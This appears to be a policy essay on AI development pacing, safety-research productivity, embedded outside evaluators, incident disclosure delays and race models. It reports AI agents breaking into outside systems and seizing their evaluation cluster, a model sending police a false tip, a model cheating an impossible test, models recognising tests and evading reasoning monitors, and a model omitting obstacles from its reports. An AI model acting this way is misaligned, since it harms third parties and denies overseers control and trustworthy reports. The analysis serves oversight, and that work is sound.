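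The researcher puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude limits on compute, and 95% if governments carry out the group's own ten-year plan well, which would be very hard. These are personal guesses. The researcher thinks using the extra time well matters more than getting it, since a crude slowdown raises the estimate by 30 percentage points and good management adds another 45.

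### Can a government promise both safety and a deadline?

Advocates of pacing tend to promise limits on both danger and delay. Gan asks when a government can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

The scenario is again the AI Futures Project's 18-month path from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows no stage to come more than 12 months late, and the whole process can last at most 30 months. The ceiling limits the combined hazard from three companies to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each company.

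Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard, the danger from merely having it, would be 2.82 a month. A catastrophe would be almost certain within two months. Researchers therefore have to cut the hazard 57-fold, which means halving it about 5.8 times. The shortest time in which they could do so is

T = ln(h/c) / (r × a)

In this formula, h is the unprotected hazard, c is the ceiling, r is the fastest rate at which safety knowledge can grow, and a is the actual productivity of safety research as a fraction of what Gan assumes. With every chip devoted to safety, r is 0.236 per month, so each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2 months.

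If the company devoted every chip to safety, the research would take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy. Productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value. The true minimum is higher, because a company that devoted every chip to safety would never develop the final system.

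Gan assumes that using more compute for safety has diminishing returns, so extra compute alone can't close the gap. A company that normally uses 5% of its compute for safety removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month. Raising that share to 100% uses twenty times as much compute but produces only 2.7 times as much safety knowledge.

### Learn first, then replay

Gan also finds a policy that would keep both promises by taking advantage of growing compute. For the first year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research, while its total compute quadruples. It can then carry out the development it would have done at full speed, exactly a year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven-eighths goes to safety research until the final system is finished.

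This policy also addresses the overhang argument. A company that resumed with half of its enlarged compute would race to catch up, but under this policy it deliberately develops AI no faster than it originally would have. The extra chips are used to make AI safer instead of more capable, provided somebody can enforce the limit when the pause ends.

Gan's learn-then-replay policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because advancing to the final system adds as much hazard as having it, so researchers need one more halving. Gan can't say whether any policy would work if productivity falls between the two figures.

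| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None |
| One year of learning, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% |
| One year of learning, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% on safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |

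At its limit of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and the assumed productivity. Its 13% loss of services over five years comes entirely at the beginning. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year figure is low only because services become so much more valuable afterward. A company with investors and high electricity costs seems very unlikely to agree to this. Even the policy with the smallest overall loss in the table would cut services by about half in the first two years.

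If safety research turns out less productive than expected, either the delay or the risk has to grow. A risk ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe but allows a longer delay. In Gan's simulation, the delay under a ceiling is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Fixed shares of compute keep the timetable unchanged but let the risk grow. A government more worried about a rival than about an accident would presumably prefer fixed shares.

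### Where the numbers come from

The 75% risk and the 40% that good safety rules could achieve are both the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan treats that improvement as the effect of a year's pause and works backward to the productivity that would produce it, so the 8.3% a month is the group's guess in another form.

A different guess can change the answer. If the group had thought its rules would cut the risk only to 60%, the same method would give less than half the productivity. Researchers would then need about 32 months to get under the same ceiling, two more than the deadline allows. If instead the full-speed risk were 10%, near the upper end of the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, the original productivity would get them under the ceiling in about six months of all-out safety research, and both promises would be easy to keep. Gan's main contribution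 is to show how the answer depends on the inputs, which would be useful even if every number in the scenario were wrong.

Learn-then-replay also depends heavily on knowledge carrying over, because the company does much of its safety research on its weakest model and relies on the results to protect people from its strongest. If half of that knowledge no longer applies as capabilities rise, the policy needs higher productivity than assumed to succeed.

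### When to pause

A month's pause lowers the total hazard when

m × A > w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the hazard still to come and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start of Gan's scenario, with the usual spending on safety, the left side is about 0.119 and the right side is 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 the balance has reversed. The current model is already dangerous, and there is little development left for new knowledge to protect.

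Stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would favor a later pause. Gan tests this with a one-year pause that moves compute from capabilities research to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, starting immediately is still best. If half the early knowledge also stops being useful, starting in month 9 is best, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

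Bostrom's advice to reach AGI first and pause afterward relies on a much larger improvement. In his example, safety work becomes more than twenty times as productive once AGI exists. So the disagreement is mostly about how much better safety research gets when researchers can work with the real system. Timing also matters, because Gan's early pause begins when AI can automate all coding, much later than the early slowdown Christiano argued against in 2023.

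### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists who study new technologies distinguish knowledge gained over time from knowledge gained through use. Someone may discover a side effect years after a product's launch even if sales never grow, while other dangers appear only when a company builds a bigger version. Extra time directly helps people discover the first kind of danger, but not the second.

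*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to be harmful. Some industries that adopt it won't be able to go back. The paper assumes that society learns about the risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. It is then best for industries to adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it is least dangerous.

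In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because it is more powerful and does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years of delay matter less. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) specify that this holds only if the potential damage is large.

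However, the example gives little support to a short slowdown. After one year without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls only from 20% to 19.2%, and after 20 such years it is still above 8%. Advocates of a one- or two-year slowdown therefore need a much faster way to learn about the risk. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence about a misaligned AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to.

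Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, mostly for simplicity, that using the technology doesn't help society learn about it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) shows that if regulators instead learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it, because problems surface sooner. This reasoning applies to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since a company can withdraw it, but not to a loss of control, where a catastrophe might be the first clear evidence of the problem.

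All three economists are concerned with how widely people use AI. A government could follow Gans and encourage wide use of existing models while slowing work on stronger ones.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't scale back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it keeps more of the gains or because others bear more of the harm. It may also know things the regulator doesn't.

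They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in charge, sets that as the maximum, and raises or lowers later limits as evidence comes in. Below the limit, the company can do as it likes without paying a tax.

If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it must have a reason to wait, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason good enough for it to slow down is good enough for society too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would under its own plan, however little it knows about the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case.

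They also prove that it is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to enforce later. Later enforcement matters because a company that expects the regulator to back down will plan for that. The result also holds when waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, even if harms become harder to fix as the technology grows.

This is a strong argument for limits that change as evidence arrives, which OpenAI's Pachocki and the Institute for Progress have proposed. But it doesn't settle how fast AI should go, who should set the limit or how to enforce it. If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, the best speed limit could be very high. The model also includes only one company and no rival country.

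Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 pause letter now looks premature because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated computers that summer. Those attacks did little damage, so Koh and Sanguanmoo are probably still right about 2023, but the attacks make a speed limit look more useful now than it did in 2023.

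### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Amodei's view that today's models have made this research far more productive is plausible, but it doesn't give a regulator a number to use.

OpenAI's staffing figures record how much time people spent on safety, which is easier to measure than what that work achieved. AI can become less safe even as safety research increases, if the models improve faster than the safety methods.

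The evidence on whether AI can do safety research is mixed. OpenAI's agents have quickly become better at short research tasks, and some safety research consists of similar work. But designing new tests of AI is a central part of safety research, and METR found that models were not useful for this. Researchers can more often automate checks for capability gains than checks for safety, so automation could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capabilities research.

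Researchers could at least measure how well safety methods carry over to newer models. Developers keep their old models, so a team could take a method that worked on one generation, apply it unchanged to the next two or three, and record how much of the protection remains. Better evidence could also reduce the loss of services from caution. In Gan's scenario, a government that can rule out only productivity values below 0.69 has to accept a 13% loss of services over five years. If it could rule out all values below the assumed one, the loss would fall to 4.1%.

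## Does outside scrutiny work at the present pace?

In the second half of 2026, outside evaluators began working in the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI while both companies were still disclosing break-ins by their own AI agents. The plans for external accountability can now be compared with what happened. Access, one of the five requirements, improved quickly, but no evaluator gained the power to stop a model.

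### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models up to July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities. It then claims that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Finally, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of what remains.

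In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

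METR's best guess was that the risk really was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

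A reassurance that rests on weak models expires as the models improve. Roughly, the risk is

R = c × m × s

where c is the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, m is the chance that an able model would try, and s is the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. With invented values of 2%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If c rises to 50% and the other two stay the same, the risk is 2.5%. METR's doubts were about m and s, the factors that will matter most once c is high.

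In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence, which came partly from a survey of how the company's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were crude, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

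METR also objected in May that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from research speeding up greatly without being fully automated. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before.

That estimate came out alongside METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it looked as though they had crossed it.

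A warning threshold is useful only if somebody notices in time that a model has crossed it. METR raised the possibility of a crossing 16 weeks after the date the report covered. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its February report, which shows that the developer could change the standard.

### What evaluators inside the companies can see

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

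Anthropic had softened its position by October 8 and announced much better terms a week later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. The lowest tier does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, and the top tier also gets employee-like access. METR is the only organization in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

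OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's team will look for attempts by models to subvert human control of themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists limits on that work. The two arrangements differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to staff.

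| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about subversion, for particular models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or trade-secret reasons |
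| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

The other three assessors at OpenAI have narrower jobs. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

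Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say these terms fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it hard for that employee to report a problem quietly.

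OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can also ask to speak to more people. It can't publish a finding that rests on a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, which is a reasonable protection against rumor. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

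Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is pleased that OpenAI chose good evaluators without being forced to. But he notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. The Accord left access unspecified, so a company can satisfy it with much less than it promised elsewhere.

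### Friends, job offers and money

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, so it avoids the financial conflict of interest that ruined Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, but it has other ties to them. Mother Jones reports that a co-author of METR's November study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require evaluators in that position to step aside. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies.

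The ties extend to OpenAI. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety and security throughout the company. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, though Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

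The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) argues that METR can't be impartial because it grew out of an organization led by Christiano, a former housemate of Amodei, and because several of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. But the article doesn't identify any finding that METR softened. METR's published reviews contain some of the most damaging criticism of Anthropic's safety case, which a friendly auditor would be unlikely to publish.

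The more practical problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR works at both companies, and few other groups have its experience. If either company stopped cooperating, METR would lose access there and could not compel the company to restore it.

### Evidence that the public can't check

Information about danger is often also valuable to competitors. When METR studied how fast Anthropic was moving, the company redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI's own report on the same subject contained richer data but involved no outside investigator. That report also reached a more modest conclusion, that OpenAI's models were improving only slightly faster than before. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies really differ that much or whether the missing evidence would explain the difference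 in findings.

Auditors also lack clear claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. A model can do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to do well on them.

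Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend less effort certifying companies' claims and more effort investigating open questions and publishing the evidence. Companies would learn from one another's methods, which they rarely share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help write the standards. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one by seeing how each reached its conclusions.

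This is a better plan than asking for a verdict on whether a company is "safe", but publication can also help competitors go faster, as Anthropic said when it defended its cuts. That argument is much weaker for evidence that a monitor missed something or that a model learned to game a safety test. At present the company decides what to cut, and the evaluator can only object. An independent person with access to the full report could instead decide which kind of evidence each proposed cut concerns.

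### Tests that models may recognize

Evaluators also depend on models behaving the same way in tests as they would elsewhere. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterward. All three are harder if a model can recognize a test or hide what it is doing.

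In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that both problems were growing. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In simulated escapes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute doesn't think any other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

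A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. To see why this matters, suppose testers run N independent tests and see no bad behavior. They can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behavior is below about 3/N, so 1,000 clean tests imply a rate below 0.3%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the tests it doesn't suspect tell them anything about its behavior elsewhere. If it suspects a fraction a of them, the limit becomes

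3 / (N × (1 − a))

With a at 0.96, only 40 of the 1,000 tests count, and the limit rises to 7.5%, which is 25 times as high.

That is a worst case, since a model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during real work, because a model that always suspects one can't save its bad behavior for when nobody is watching. The 96% figure makes good test results much weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 wasn't pretending, though it doesn't prove that the model was.

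Some models misbehave even when testers are watching. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts.

A simpler problem with capability tests is that they become too easy as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues had to replace METR's old task set this year. An evaluator who is always writing harder tests has less time to study what models do with their new abilities.

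### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

A company can disclose a lot about its models without giving outsiders a say in what it does next, as OpenAI did with its Astra models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the first Astra model, appeared on September 3 and included alignment tests by the UK institute and Apollo. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company told readers to weigh the results against the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

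David Robinson, who led the writing of that safety report, resigned about a month later. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson thinks AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that new rules won't fix this without a change in culture. He is not especially worried about human extinction, so his criticism can't be attributed to an extreme view of the danger.

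OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and held back its most capable models again in September. On November 17 it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next Astra model. Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Its alignment scores were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

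OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting the results plainly but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they really mattered. He also sees the similar alignment scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't show whether the model has become better at passing the tests or has stayed about as well behaved.

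The system card came out one day after OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors. Even if Apollo had started immediately, its four-month assessment would have lasted until mid-March. If METR's trend continues, AI time horizons will more than double in that much time. Apollo's findings may improve later models, but they couldn't have affected this release.

Two weeks after the release, Altman and Brockman proposed that the first agreed limit on AI capabilities should depend partly on whether people can still follow what a model is doing. GPT-6.2 Astra's results had worsened on some tests of this. OpenAI broke no rule, because the limit didn't exist, but an outside body with a standard and the authority to enforce it would at least have had to decide whether the decline was acceptable.

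### From event to disclosure

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so it probably did no harm. But Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

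A more serious gap lasted much longer. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters weren't running on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models. The public learned of this on August 14, when Anthropic published its risk report.

The table compares these delays with two others and shows how much AI time horizons would have grown during each one on METR's current trend.

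| What happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent broke into Medicare portal, June | September | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Claude sent police a false tip, July | Around two months later | About 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Evaluators finished finding flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, August 11 | October 22 | 10 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic closed the gap in its biological filters, April | August 14 | About 4 months | 2.2 times |
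| Anthropic's risk report assessed its models as of July 15 | METR's reviews on October 20 and November 5 | 14 to 16 weeks | About 2 times |

Some delay is sensible. Evaluators who find a security flaw normally give the company time to fix it before making it public, so that attackers can't exploit it first. That could justify the ten weeks in the third row, but it doesn't explain why the Australian government didn't learn until September about a break-in at its own health service.

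Legal deadlines for reporting incidents solve only part of this problem. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so it doesn't help if nobody at the company has noticed the incident. The Medicare breach and the police tip may also have been too minor to count. A regulator that wants to see warning signs has to collect reports of small failures and check whether companies are looking for them.

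METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it, which also gives a rough idea of how long useful scrutiny takes. A review like these might fit within the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before a much more capable model helps build the next one, but it would not fit within Anthropic's present wait of 14 days.

### What investigators established

The best-known incident of the summer was the attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes how the agents ended up controlling the computer cluster running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. But the agents didn't treat people as obstacles, and they weren't trying to take over completely.

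METR published an outside investigation on August 26. Cotra says METR explained its methods and gave enough evidence for a careful reader to interpret the incident about as well as she could. METR didn't publish its prompts or code, so nobody could repeat the analysis exactly. Even so, the investigation let outsiders debate what the agents had done without relying entirely on OpenAI's account.

A company can describe its own failures too favorably. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that explanation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agrees the letter could have been handled better. By then, Anthropic had asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four of the incidents.

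Outsiders can also find problems before they cause an incident. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI's own staff had built and were relying on to monitor its agents. In those three weeks, the two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

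OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own that it had done so. Evaluators should at least be able to return and test the repairs, because a faulty fix could make everyone more confident without making them safer.

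### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Government agencies can investigate AI companies without being invited. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Axios, the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

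The inquiry has much more power to get access than any voluntary program, because a company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court. Its legal standard is less suitable, because the FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power covers a company that exaggerates its safeguards or injures its customers, but a company that openly warned that its next model might be dangerous, and then built it anyway, wouldn't obviously have deceived anyone.

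Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, consequences that METR has no power to impose. But the FTC is investigating past events and hasn't announced any findings.

California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. The two numbers may not cover the same kind of event, and no court has tested California's claim. The lawsuit could settle the matter, because each side can demand the other's records before a trial. But at the present pace, companies may release several generations of models before a judge rules.

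### What has improved

Supporters of outside accountability can point to much progress in a few months. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its misalignment risk. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's assessors can now explain how redactions affect their conclusions, a right METR and Redwood lacked in the summer.

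Companies have also disclosed things that embarrassed them. Besides the missing biological filters, Anthropic's August report described unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. After its criticism in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the published version of its February report. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic also hardened its test environments after its own incidents and temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access.

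These changes are real, and they are evidence that scrutiny is not merely for show. They are weaker support for going faster, because outsiders found faults mostly where a company had let them look, and the company decided whether to change anything. OpenAI's pauses in training were the most expensive response to the summer's failures, and OpenAI itself decided when to start and end them.

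## Does competition between companies defeat the safeguards?

A company that slows down on its own can lose customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't. If those losses are large enough, every company may cut back on safety even though all of them would prefer to be careful. Voluntary safeguards would then fail in a close race, when people need them most.

### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

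Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and all teams begin with the same safety level. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ on average. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

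s = µ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. When µ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. Having more teams or more enmity reduces safety.

The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own skill, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. That isn't worthwhile if s is Δ/e or less, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, which is very low when the lead is narrow.

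These are the risks of disaster at e = 1:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | All skills are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against four others. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. For two teams that know each other's skills, at µ = 1, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 67% to 42%.

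Risk is lowest in this model when teams know the least, which counts against having outsiders test AI systems and publish the results. But the model's teams each choose a safety level once and can't react to one another, while real companies can speed up or slow down when they learn what a rival is doing.

### When companies can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety methods improve at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of those methods, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

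Let k be the rate at which racing raises both companies' profits, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If two level companies keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only g × k, but they avoid the danger. They do better this way than by racing if the yearly hazard of racing exceeds

(1 − g) × k

For example, if racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the hazard has to exceed 5% a year. The companies always race when the hazard is low, and pace themselves without government involvement when it is high enough. In between, either outcome can last, and each company does what it expects the other to do, much as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

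This result is more encouraging than the 2013 model's, but the companies consider only their own lost profits. In the example, they would race at a hazard of 4% a year, which almost nobody else would accept. Also, only the leader holds back, since a company that is behind races until it catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide a new model until release, it can build a long lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. An embedded evaluator who confirmed how capable each company's internal models were could therefore help companies restrain one another, even without the power to stop anything. Their finding seems to fit today's companies better than the earlier result does, because these companies release models every few weeks and watch one another closely.

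### Why companies race when they expect to lose

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding companies shifts resources toward speed. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

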